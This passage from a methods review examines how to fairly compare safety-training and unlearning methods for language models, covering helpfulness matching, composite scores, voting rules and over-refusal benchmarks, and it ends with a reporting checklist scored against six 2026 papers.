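Every score in the table also corresponds to a tiny p-value, so the test could still easily distinguish each model from one never trained on the deleted authors. Comparing methods at the same level of helpfulness shows which one forgets more, but even that method may forget far too little.

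### The precedent from fairness research

Researchers in algorithmic fairness ran into the same difficulty earlier. They study models that make decisions about people, and one common goal is error rate parity, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, such as racial groups. Meeting this requirement usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

The simplest way to equalize error rates across groups is postprocessing. A model gives each person a score, and the decision depends on whether the score is above a threshold. Postprocessing leaves the scores alone and sets a separate threshold for each group, choosing the thresholds that give the best accuracy while keeping error rates equal. Hundreds of later papers proposed more complicated methods and reported better results.

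Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested those claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They defend postprocessing, a method Hardt had helped to propose. They found two common errors in the earlier comparisons.

One error was to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually required postprocessing to equalize error rates exactly, partly because popular software offered only that version, while the newer methods left some gap in error rates between groups. Suppose postprocessing gives 78% accuracy with no gap, and a new method gives 80% with a gap of five points. The new method looks more accurate, but postprocessing might reach 81% with the same gap.

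The other error was to compare methods built on different base models. A new method that starts from a more accurate kind of model than the baseline may get better results even if its way of enforcing fairness is worse.

Cruz and Hardt fixed the first problem by writing software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which estimates how accurate a model would be without its fairness constraint. They take a fairness-trained model's scores, drop the requirement of equal error rates, and choose new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy. They can then compare the accuracy of two models that were hard to compare because one was fairer and the other more accurate.

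For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random configurations of each of 20 algorithms, which included four standard kinds of model and their combinations with five fairness methods. They unprocessed all 1,000 using validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then reset that model's thresholds for each permitted gap, from zero upward in steps of 0.01, which produced a frontier from one set of scores. They compared this frontier with all 1,000 original models on test data.

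They did this in 11 scenarios, with 11,000 models in total. Ten scenarios used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as predicting income, with either four racial groups or two. The last used a smaller survey of medical expenses. In every scenario, the frontier from the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals.

Fairness methods still produced the most accurate model after unprocessing in three of the five census tasks with four groups. But the benefit came from better scores, and adjusting thresholds was still the best way to turn those scores into fair decisions. Some fairness methods also took about ten times as long to train, so the extra computing may have contributed to their accuracy.

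Cruz and Hardt acknowledge limits to this result. In theory, postprocessing should work well when a model's scores are close to the best possible, which may be true of large tables of census data. It fails in some constructed examples. The intervals on the medical data were wide, and the study didn't cover images or text.

### What carries over to language models

Both errors can occur in safety training. The levels are unequal when researchers compare a safer model from one method with a more helpful model from another. Unequal base models are easier to avoid, because researchers can start every method from the same model, but the training data can reintroduce the problem. If one method's data include thousands of extra helpful answers, its lead at a matched level may come from those answers rather than from how it teaches refusals. Training every method on the same helpful answers would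 separate the two effects.

The experimental design also carries over, with its equal number of configurations for each algorithm and its separate validation and test data.

Unprocessing works for a safety method only if the method produces a score with an adjustable cutoff, as a filter does. A fine-tuned language model has no single cutoff that determines whether it refuses or answers. Mixing its weights with those of the original model is a rough substitute, because this changes everything the model does, whereas moving a cutoff leaves the scores unchanged.

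The finding that the simplest method performs best may not carry over either. Postprocessing can set a different threshold for each group because it is told which group each person belongs to. But a language model has to infer whether a request is harmful, and much of the purpose of safety training is to improve that judgement.

### How matching can mislead

The level of helpfulness chosen for the comparison can change which method comes out ahead, as both sets of unlearning results show. Researchers don't agree on which level to use. Wang, Han and colleagues let Llama-2-7B lose 10% of its retention score, while Yang and colleagues let a model lose 15% of its MMLU score. Comparing methods at several levels is better than using one, but the levels should stay within a range that someone would use, since few developers would accept a model that had lost 60% of what it was supposed to keep.

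Mixing creates its own problem because it favours methods whose weights interpolate well. Cheng and Amiri (2026) studied the path from original to unlearned weights in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. Models often stayed close to the original for much of the path and then forgot a great deal within a short stretch. They also stopped reproducing the unwanted text before they lost the knowledge in it. A test of exact wording, such as extraction strength, may therefore suggest that a mixture partway along the path has forgotten the text when it can still answer questions about the content.

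Moving the weights along a straight line may also have side effects. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, a study of image classifiers, Shi and Wang (2025) argue that simple linear changes to a model's weights may fail to remove the unwanted information without affecting the rest. They instead train a curved path from the original weights to the unlearned ones. A method whose straight-line mixtures have such side effects could lose a matched comparison based on mixing, even if retraining with milder settings would give an excellent model.

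Wang, Han and colleagues prefer mixing to retuning because small changes in settings can alter a model sharply, and they often couldn't reach the target level even with intensive tuning. Mixing also takes much less computation and works the same way for every method. These are good reasons to use it for a first comparison, but mixing an overtrained model with the original isn't equivalent to training it less. In their results, stopping KL after two passes through the data instead of five, and then mixing as before, reduced the remaining unwanted memory from 9.5 to 2.3 and raised retention from 72.1 to 79.3.

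The mixed model also differs from the one the method's inventors proposed. Wang, Han and colleagues suggest that mixing could be useful in practice, and the difference doesn't matter if a developer would be willing to deploy a mixture. Otherwise, the comparison is between methods combined with mixing. A reasonable check is to retrain the two leading methods with settings that bring them close to the target helpfulness, and see whether they rank in the same order.

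Sampling error also affects the matching. With 400 harmless prompts and a true helpfulness score of 80, the standard error is 2 points. Between A's (92, 80) and (80, 88) models in the six-configuration example, safety falls by 1.5 points for each point of helpfulness gained. If the true helpfulness of A's model were 2 points below its measured score, the model would look about 3 points safer than a properly matched one. The helpfulness test therefore needs enough prompts to make the match precise, even though the final comparison reports only safety.

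Finally, a method can match others on one helpfulness test and still do worse on another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO preserved general ability about as well as methods like RMU that alter internal representations when tested on multiple-choice questions, but much less well when the models had to write their own answers. Someone who matched these methods on multiple-choice accuracy would miss that difference.

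Matching models on two scores doesn't ensure that they match on a third either. Cheng and Amiri connected two RMU models by a path along which forgetting and retention hardly changed. Yet a measure of how much the models reveal about their training data varied between −100 and +100, where zero is best. Dorna and colleagues, whose benchmark combines several kinds of score, point out that unlearning research has no standard for which metrics to use for selection and which for final evaluation. Until it has one, the safest approach is to match models on one helpfulness test and then run the others on the matched models, including at least one that requires written answers.

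## Combining several tests into one score

Most safety comparisons involve more than two tests. A developer may care about jailbreaks, over-refusal, general knowledge and privacy, and methods rarely rank in the same order on every test. Many papers therefore report a composite score, a single number computed from several tests. Like the two-score formulas, a composite determines how much gain on one test offsets a loss on another. It also depends on which tests the researchers include, how they group them, and whether two of the tests measure nearly the same thing.

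### One benchmark with two winners

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using ten measurements in three groups. Four measure forgetting. Two measure utility, one by summarizing how well the model answers other questions and the other by checking for gibberish. The other four measure privacy through membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. The privacy score is higher when these attacks give the same results as they do on a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three group scores, each of which is also a harmonic mean.

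GradDiff is the gradient difference method from the matched comparisons, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers. IdkDPO and IdkNLL train it to say "I don't know", the first with DPO and the second with ordinary fine-tuning. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering its confidence in the unwanted words.

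| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Composite without privacy | Composite with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
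| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Adding privacy to the score moves GradDiff from first to last among the same eight models, and SimNPO from sixth to first. GradDiff forgets so aggressively that the model responds differently to the forgotten texts than to texts it never saw, and the attacks can detect that difference.

Dorna and colleagues picked each method's configuration by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is the composite without privacy, so the selection favours that column. They left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires the reference model, which a developer who needs unlearning wouldn't have. The last column therefore ranks models that were not tuned for privacy. A milder GradDiff run might have preserved much more privacy, but we can't tell from the table.

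Unequal tuning budgets probably don't explain why either GradDiff or SimNPO won. The paper allots 27 trials to each method, but the settings it lists come to 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO, so both were tuned over fewer settings than most of the other methods.

### Checking a composite against a known answer

Unlearning researchers have an unusual advantage because, on a small benchmark, they can retrain the model without the data it is meant to forget. If the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen that data, a good composite score should rank the retrained model at or near the top.

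The retrained model scores 0.31 for forgetting, 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for utility. With privacy included, its composite is 0.58, ahead of all eight methods. Without privacy, the paper's table still lists 0.58, but the stated formula gives about 0.47, which puts the retrained model behind six of the eight. The composite without privacy therefore rewards methods for forgetting more than they should. The retrained model never saw the authors, but the forgetting score still counts it as remembering them to some extent, probably because it can guess common words and sentence patterns.

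The composite with privacy passes the check partly because its privacy score already measures similarity to the retrained model. The check is better for detecting a bad composite than for confirming a good one. It also assumes that the retrained model is the right target. That makes sense for a person who wants their data deleted, but a developer removing knowledge of weapons might be happy with a model with less of that knowledge than a retrained one.

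The privacy group, which reverses the ranking, also calls for caution because its results are the most easily upset by later changes to the model. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics using 30 models trained on the target facts and 30 trained without them. They measured how well each metric separated the two sets, and whether its results on unlearned models held up after the models were compressed or briefly retrained on the deleted facts. The four membership inference attacks that make up the privacy group separated the sets well but were the least robust of the twelve metrics.

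The same study used a composite score, the harmonic mean of separation and robustness, to decide which forgetting tests to include. Paraphrased probability, the chance the model gives to a reworded correct answer, was the worst of the twelve tests at separating the two sets of models, but it still took the fourth and last place with a score of 0.73. A test of word overlap with a reworded answer scored 0.72. With an arithmetic mean, the word-overlap test would have ranked ahead of paraphrased probability, 0.75 to 0.73.

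### How later papers changed the composite

*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the benchmark and all three groups, and tested whether unlearning works better when the optimizer updates each weight matrix as a whole. In one setting, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors. RMU scored 0.73 with the Sophia optimizer and 0.72 with the more common AdamW, while the retrained model scored 0.74. If the score had left out privacy, RMU with AdamW would have ranked first at 0.73, followed by RMU with Sophia at 0.67 and the retrained model at 0.66.

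Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, say they follow the same protocol, but their reported overall scores match the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone. Their method, EASE, uses two small helper models to estimate how much the forgotten data contributed to each prediction, then subtracts that contribution. EASE has the best overall score in five of the six settings in the main table. In two of the six, it also beats the retrained model it is meant to imitate.

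Their table includes a separate "forget quality" score, the p-value of a test that compares a model's answers with the retrained model's. If this score is included in the harmonic mean as a third component, EASE comes first in four settings instead of five. On the larger Llama model with 5% of the authors to forget, it scores 0.66, behind the 0.67 of SOUL, a method that changes the optimizer. With forget quality included, EASE also beats the retrained model in only one setting. EASE keeps most of its lead, so leaving out forget quality matters less here than in the original benchmark. But a p-value is awkward to average with the other scores because it depends partly on the number of test questions.

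Even combined scores with the same three parts may not be comparable between papers. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the retrained model's forgetting score is 0.31 in the original benchmark and about 0.65 in *Spectral Unlearning*. The two papers evidently compute or scale the score differently, so a reader can't compare a method's score in one with scores in the other.

### Tests that share a blind spot

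Adding tests helps only if they fail in different ways. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two failures that several standard metrics all missed. In one, after unlearning by gradient ascent, a model asked about an invented author's parents kept repeating the word "always". It scored zero on all three measures of remaining knowledge, a perfect result for forgetting.

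In the second case, NPO was supposed to make the model forget that an invented author writes in English. The unlearned model still gave the right answer, but in fewer words. Its probability of producing the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and a measure of its preference for the true answer fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Subtracting each final score from 1 and averaging gives a forgetting score of 0.80 out of 1, although the model had not forgotten the fact.

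Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Making one sentence less likely therefore makes others more likely, often rewordings of the same fact. Li and colleagues propose having a language model judge whether answers read naturally and how closely those answers match the original. The gibberish check in the composite from Dorna and colleagues should catch the first failure. Reworded test answers may help with the second, but any test that compares wording can miss a new way of stating the old fact.

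### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

The three parts of the composite score that includes privacy can also be combined in other ways. The table uses the published scores of five of the eight methods. The mean rank is a method's rank among all eight, averaged over the three parts, so lower is better.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
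| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| GradDiff | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| AltPO | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 5.0 |
| UNDIAL | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 5.7 |

SimNPO comes first in every column, so its win doesn't depend on the kind of average, though it does depend on including privacy. GradDiff ranks second of the eight by arithmetic mean but last by the other two means.

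The harmonic mean of n scores can't exceed n times the lowest score. GradDiff's privacy score is about 0.003, so its composite can't exceed about 0.01 even if it forgets perfectly and loses no utility. The composite therefore reflects almost nothing about GradDiff except its very poor privacy. Similarly, AltPO and IdkNLL have nearly the same composite, 0.15, although AltPO forgets far more than IdkNLL, which forgets hardly anything.

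Suppose forgetting and utility equally share the weight not given to privacy. For SimNPO to overtake GradDiff, privacy needs 26% of the weight with an arithmetic mean, but only 0.3% with a harmonic mean. With a harmonic mean, a minor test may therefore decide the whole comparison even if it is given a small weight.

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so doubling one score from 0.003 to 0.006 raises the mean as much as doubling another from 0.4 to 0.8. That is hard to defend when both 0.003 and 0.006 are unacceptable. As with two scores, a stated minimum is a more transparent way to disqualify models with scores that low.

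### What the safety part counts

A composite score can also inherit a problem from one of its parts. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) studies model merging, which combines the weights of several models fine-tuned for different purposes. It looks for the best share to give each of eight such models, including one trained for safety. It tests the eight models and every equal mixture of two, 36 models in all, and uses the results to predict which larger mixture will work best.

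They rank the merged models by the plain average of their scores for instruction following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. The safety score is the refusal rate on harmful requests, which doesn't measure over-refusal. To see whether this mattered, they gave 940 harmless requests to the final models from 11 methods. They then replaced the safety score with the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused.

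SLIM stayed in fourth place with Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, but with Llama-3.1-8B it fell from first to second, behind an evolutionary search that used 200 test runs instead of 36. Among methods limited to 36 runs, SLIM kept its place on both models, while several others changed places. On Llama, for example, the best of the 36 models that SLIM directly tested fell from fourth to sixth.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average with refusal-only safety | Average with balanced safety |
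|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 75.6 | 16.3 | 47.3 | 48.1 |
| Evolutionary search, 200 runs | 52.6 | 3.3 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Besides penalizing over-refusal, the new score gives safety much less influence on the ranking. Across the 11 methods on Llama, the old safety scores span 36.7 points and the new ones only 13.6, but safety still has one-fifth of the weight in the average. For SLIM to beat the evolutionary search, safety must count at least 0.66 times as much as each other test under the refusal-only score, and about three times as much under the balanced score. A researcher who corrects a safety score this way should also reconsider its weight.

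Jeong and colleagues also varied the weight of safety in the selection score, using SLIM's predictions rather than measuring new merged models. On Llama, the safety model makes up 30% of the mixture when all tests have equal weight. That share falls to 13% when safety has three-quarters of the weight of each other test. Halving safety's weight removes the safety model from the mixture, although it only lowers safety's part of the total score from 20% to 11%. On Gemma, the safety model stays in the mixture until safety's weight reaches zero.

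The same small change in weight is therefore harmless with one starting model and removes the safety training entirely with the other. The only way to find out which would happen was to try it, and this takes almost no extra work when the test scores are already saved.

### Which test stands for over-refusal

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested AlignBeam, which makes a model safer without changing its weights. At the start of each answer, it blends the model's word predictions with those of a small model trained for safety. A setting called α controls how much the small model contributes. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety score pools results from two sets of harmful requests. The two helpfulness scores are 100 minus the over-refusal rates reported for OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest, respectively.

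| α | Safety | Helpfulness, OR-Bench-Hard | Helpfulness, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16.6 | 84.9 | 93.3 |
| 0.10 | 38.0 | 82.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.25 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 83.6 |
| 0.50 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 75.6 |
| 0.75 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 76.0 |

Raising α from 0.10 to 0.50 increases the safety score by 53 points and lowers helpfulness by only 2.4 points when helpfulness is measured on OR-Bench-Hard. On XSTest, the same change lowers helpfulness by 18.8 points, and over-refusal rises from 6.7% in the unmodified model to 24.4%. Choosing the safest model with a helpfulness score of at least 80 gives α = 0.75 and a safety score of 90.4 if helpfulness is measured on OR-Bench-Hard, but α = 0.25 and a safety score of 75.8 if it is measured on XSTest. Averaging the two helpfulness scores also gives α = 0.25.

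Chawla and colleagues say the difference arises because XSTest's ambiguous prompts are more sensitive to the small model's tendency to refuse. A simpler explanation may be that their XSTest figures cover all 450 prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones. If the reported rate counts refusals of unsafe prompts, some of the "over-refusal" is correct behaviour and would rise as the model became safer. At α = 0.50 the model refused about 110 of the 450 prompts, so in principle every refusal could have been of an unsafe prompt. A rate for the 250 harmless prompts alone would settle this.

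The XSTest results also vary between runs. In the paper's main evaluation, with the same α = 0.50 and other controls, the reported rate is 40.0% instead of 24.4%. The standard error with 450 prompts is only about 2 points, so the difference must come from something other than the sample of prompts. The OR-Bench-Hard rates in the two evaluations are much closer, at 22.3% and 20.2%.

The combined score also depends on which safety tests it includes. In the main evaluation, the model refused 94.4% of the requests in AdvBench and 79.6% of those in HarmBench's standard set, but only 19.7% of those in WildJailbreak, which places harmful requests inside longer stories. Pooling the prompts from the first two tests gives a refusal rate of 90.8%. Pooling all three gives 44.1%, because WildJailbreak has 1,315 prompts and the other two have 687 combined. Averaging the three test scores gives 64.6%. A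 paper could report any of these three combined figures as the model's safety score.

### Duplicated tests

Pooling the prompts from all tests gives the largest test the most weight. Averaging the test scores avoids this but gives more weight to the quality with the most tests. Suppose a composite averages one safety test and one helpfulness test, and someone adds a second safety test that gives almost the same results as the first. The weight on safety rises from 0.50 to about 0.67. In the six-configuration example, method B wins when the weight on safety is below 0.60 and method A wins when it is above, so adding the second safety test changes the winner from B to A.

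Grouping similar tests before combining them prevents this. Dorna and colleagues group their tests, and the grouping determines which method ranks first. Utility has only two of the ten measurements but gets a third of the weight. A single harmonic mean of all ten would reduce utility's weight to a fifth. That would help RMU, which trails SimNPO most on utility, and RMU would rank first with about 0.51 to SimNPO's 0.48.

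Two of the four privacy attacks also look like near-duplicates, because they got the same separation and robustness scores in the paper's test of metrics. Since both are in the privacy group, they can't increase the weight on privacy, but they do give one kind of attack more influence over the group's score.

When the groups aren't obvious, researchers can let similar tests share weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out formal requirements for this. Its central idea is that a near-copy of a test should share the original's existing weight and leave the weights of dissimilar tests almost unchanged.

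It is hard to decide which tests count as similar. Correlated scores are a useful warning that two tests may be similar, but they don't prove it. If every configuration in a sweep lies along one trade-off, safety and over-refusal scores will be almost perfectly correlated, but a developer still needs to measure both. Someone has to examine the content of the tests as well as the correlation between their scores.

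### Ranks and votes

Ranking the models on each test and combining the ranks avoids the problem of different scales, but it ignores how far apart the models' scores are, as this invented example shows.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge test | Mean score | Mean rank, P and Q only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 70 | 76.7 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
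| Q | 60 | 72 | 72 | 68.0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| R1 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60.0 | – | 2.67 |
| R2 | 75 | 45 | 45 | 55.0 | – | 3.67 |

With only P and Q in the table, P has the better mean score and Q has the better mean rank. Q wins two tests by 2 points each, P wins one by 30, and the mean rank counts each win equally. Most developers would probably prefer P.

Adding R1 and R2 puts P ahead on mean rank as well, although P's and Q's scores have not changed. R1 and R2 fall between P and Q on jailbreaks, which pushes Q from second place to fourth on that test. P beats both new models on every test, so nobody would pick R1 or R2. In a comparison of training methods, they could be two settings of a poor third method that one paper includes and another leaves out.

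The mean rank is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, with tests as voters and models as candidates. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this and other voting rules to benchmarks with many tasks. One alternative is pairwise majority voting, where one model beats another if it does better on more tests. Q beats P by two tests to one, and adding R1 and R2 can't change that.

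Majority voting across tests can produce a cycle. Suppose one test ranks three models P, Q, R, a second ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. P beats Q on two tests, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Take any rule that turns each test's ranking of three or more models into one overall ranking. Four requirements seem reasonable:

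- The rule gives a consistent order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test always decides the result.

No rule meets all four. Mean rank breaks the third requirement, as R1 and R2 showed, and majority voting breaks the first.

The theorem doesn't apply to a plain mean of scores, because a mean uses the sizes of the differences as well as the order. P's mean stays at 76.7 whatever else is in the table. But someone has to decide how many points on one test are equivalent to a point on another, which ranks seemed to make unnecessary. Rescaling every test by the range of scores in the table makes the result depend on the other entries again, as it does with two scores.

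*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) looked for the same kind of instability in seven real benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about which models were better, the more easily changes that should not matter altered its overall ranking. If all the tests agree, almost any rule for combining them gives a stable ranking, but most of the tests are redundant. A safety evaluation deliberately includes tests where doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on another, so its combined score is likely to be among the less stable ones.

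Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but real tests may produce only some of them. The economist Duncan Black had already found a condition under which majority voting never produces a cycle when the number of tests is odd. The condition is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each test ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower moving away from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked.

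A sweep over the strength of one safety method may well have this property. The strongest setting scores best on a jailbreak test, the weakest scores best on an over-refusal test, and a setting in between may score best on a test of general quality. The middle setting then beats each of the others on two of the three tests. More generally, if the tests are ordered by the strength of their best-scoring settings, the winner is the setting that scores best on the middle test.

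Researchers can check whether this holds from a table of scores before they combine any ranks. It is less likely to hold between different training methods, which may differ in more than one way. Even where it does hold, adding two more jailbreak tests would change which test is in the middle and make the strongest setting win, so a consistent order still depends on which tests the researchers include.

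## What a trustworthy comparison should report

To check a comparison of safety training methods, readers need to know what the researchers searched, how they picked a model and what the other runs scored. Researchers already have most of this information when they write the paper.

### Eight items

Each item guards against a failure covered in an earlier section, named in brackets.

1. The selection rule, the reason for it and the runs it chose from, fixed before anyone sees test scores. Otherwise researchers can try several rules and keep the most flattering one (Rules for picking one model).
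2. The search space and the number of trials for each method. A narrow range or a bigger budget can decide the winner (Running the sweep).
3. Both scores for every run, including failed ones. A discarded run might have won under another rule (When the picking rule can reverse a ranking).
4. The frontier, with its uncertainty. Noise can look like a trade-off (Showing the whole trade-off).
5. The ranking under at least three rules, and the weights or floors at which it changes. An F1-style score, a weighted score and a safety floor make a good set because they trade the two scores differently (When the picking rule can reverse a ranking).
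6. Separate data for selection and testing. The winner of a sweep usually had some luck on the prompts used to pick it (Running the sweep).
7. Two reference rows, one for the untrained model and one for a model that refuses everything. They show whether the training was worth its cost and how much a rule rewards blanket refusal (What is compared).
8. A file of per-run results, so that other people can apply their own rules (Published comparisons ranked again).

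The first item includes the list of eligible runs because that list is easy to leave out. Zbib and colleagues state their safety floor clearly and give the lowest over-refusal rate available at floors of 85, 90 and 95. They report that no tested Fanar candidate reaches 95. But they also use a measured DPO run of Fanar to estimate a missing result, and working backwards from that estimate gives the run a safety score of about 97.2, with 30.1% over-refusal.

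The list apparently leaves out DPO runs and models with an added safety filter. It gives 18.6% over-refusal for the larger Qwen model at a safety floor of 85, but the same model with a filter scored 86.9 for safety with 11.6% over-refusal.

Leaving the rule vague causes more trouble. Yang and colleagues tried several settings for each unlearning method and "reported the best performance", without defining "best". Their appendix includes some of the discarded runs. In one task, which removes knowledge useful for cyberattacks, they reported a mild run of SimNPO. It lowered the score on the unwanted knowledge by 9.8 points and the MMLU score by 3.9, while the discarded run lowered them by 18.5 and 29.3.

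For FLAT, a method that trains on replacement answers, the paper reported the harsh run, which removed 19.5 points and lowered MMLU by 34.9. The discarded run removed 1.4 points and did not lower MMLU. A weighted score explains both choices only if it counts forgetting 1.9 to 2.9 times as much as MMLU. On the paper's own equally weighted overall score, the discarded FLAT run gets 1.7 and the reported one gets −15.4. CALIBURN gets 10.2, so it would have won either way, but the choice of run makes FLAT look much worse than it had to.

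### A minimum version, a full version and their costs

The minimum version needs no new training. Researchers state the selection rule and the search space, publish a table of their existing runs, and use the saved scores to rank the methods under three selection rules. They also plot the runs with sampling errors. They evaluate the untrained model once, but they don't need to evaluate a model that refuses everything, because it scores 100 for safety and 0 for helpfulness wherever refusing counts as safe. They can split the existing prompts into random halves for selection and testing, although this makes each half's sampling error about 41% larger. This work might take a researcher a day or two.

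The full version adds equal budgets, wide search ranges, repeated seeds, fresh test prompts, error bars on the swap points and a dated plan. Suppose a study trains 27 configurations for each of five methods. It then retrains three finalists per method with two more seeds, and each method's final pick with three new seeds. This takes 135 + 30 + 15 = 180 runs. The table lists training costs estimated from published running times.

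| Training | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 180 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, preference training | 0.75 | 135 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 2,400 examples | 0.99 | 178 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 26,000 examples | 11.5 | 2,070 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 262,000 examples plus general data | 289.2 | 52,056 |

The running time in the first row comes from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others come from Li and colleagues. The two groups used different GPUs, so the comparison is rough.

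Testing takes less GPU time. Jeong and colleagues used 5.2 GPU-hours to build and score 36 merged versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks, or about nine minutes each. At that rate, 180 models take 26 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the study in the first row costs about $480 including testing, and the one in the last row about $156,000. The full version is therefore realistic for most academic work on small models and datasets, but not for large ones.

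Saved checkpoints can reduce the number of training runs a sweep needs. When Zbib and colleagues trained ALLaM on the 70/30 mixture, the model scored 98.2 for safety and 60.1 for helpfulness at checkpoint 50, and 92.4 and 80.5 at checkpoint 200. That one run gave two widely separated points. A checkpoint isn't quite the same as a shorter run, though, because the learning rate would have fallen faster in a run planned to end there.

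### What existing standards ask for

Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complete a checklist that asks whether the paper gives its data splits and hyperparameters and explains how they were chosen. It also asks about error bars. Its guidance on computing resources asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. The answer can show that there were unreported runs, but not what they scored.

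REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for research that uses machine learning to make scientific claims. It comes closest to the standard above because it has researchers report how they selected the final model and why their metric was suitable.

STREAM (2025) covers the reports that companies publish about new models, starting with tests of chemical and biological risks. Draft guidance (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. Both deal mainly with testing an existing model, so neither addresses how a researcher picked that model from a sweep.

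| Standard | Selection rule | All runs | Sensitivity to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | How the authors chose hyperparameters | Only whether extra computing took place | No |
| REFORMS | Yes, with a reason for the metric | A description of the models trained, not every score | No |
| STREAM | No | No | No |
| NIST draft | No | No | No |

A paper can therefore satisfy any of the four without telling readers that a slightly different weight would change the winner.

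### Six papers from 2026

The next table compares six papers against the list. They were chosen because they publish enough detail to check, so they are not a representative sample. *Swiss-Knife* is a borderline case because it steers a fixed model instead of retraining it.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAST, a method that applies safety training to only some of a language model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on. CAST estimates how much safety training would conflict with general ability in each head, then trains only the quarter with the least conflict.

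| Item | Zbib | Yang | Li | Cai | Nguyen | Karmakar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule and reason | Yes | No | Yes | One setting | No | All weightings reported |
| Search space and trials | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Own method only | Yes |
| Both scores for every run | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Averages only | Own method only | Partly |
| Frontier with uncertainty | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
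| Three rules and swap points | Three floors | Partly | No | No | No | Three summaries |
| Separate selection data | No | No | Partly | Nothing to pick | No | Held-out prompts |
| Untrained model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuse-everything row | Nearly | No | No | No | No | No |

Scores in tables, plots or released files all count towards "Both scores for every run". The entry for Zbib and colleagues in the last row is "nearly" because of their refusal-only models.

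None of the six papers gives swap points, but their published scores are enough to calculate some. Li and colleagues compare their safety training dataset, LIS, with others. LIS ranks first at every safety weight below 0.90 on one starting model and below 0.78 on the other. With a safety floor of 95, it ranks first on the first model but falls below the floor on the second. These wide ranges are stronger evidence for LIS than the F1-style score that the paper leads with. However, the researchers used the same training settings for every dataset, and they had tuned those settings for 2,400 examples. Some of the other datasets are far larger and might have done better with their own settings.

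Karmakar and colleagues rank *Swiss-Knife* first on a harmonic mean, on hypervolume and in paired comparisons with each rival, but it ties for last on safety alone. In a weighted score where quality and honesty equally share the weight not given to safety, it leads until safety has about 85% of the weight. Above that, Best-of-N, which writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, scores higher.

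CALIBURN's lead is less secure on Qwen2.5-7B, one of its starting models, where the rival method SatImp has the better overall score, 41.6 to 40.3. CALIBURN removes 2.2 points more of the unwanted knowledge than SatImp but loses 3.6 points more on MMLU, so it wins only if forgetting has more than about 62% of the weight.

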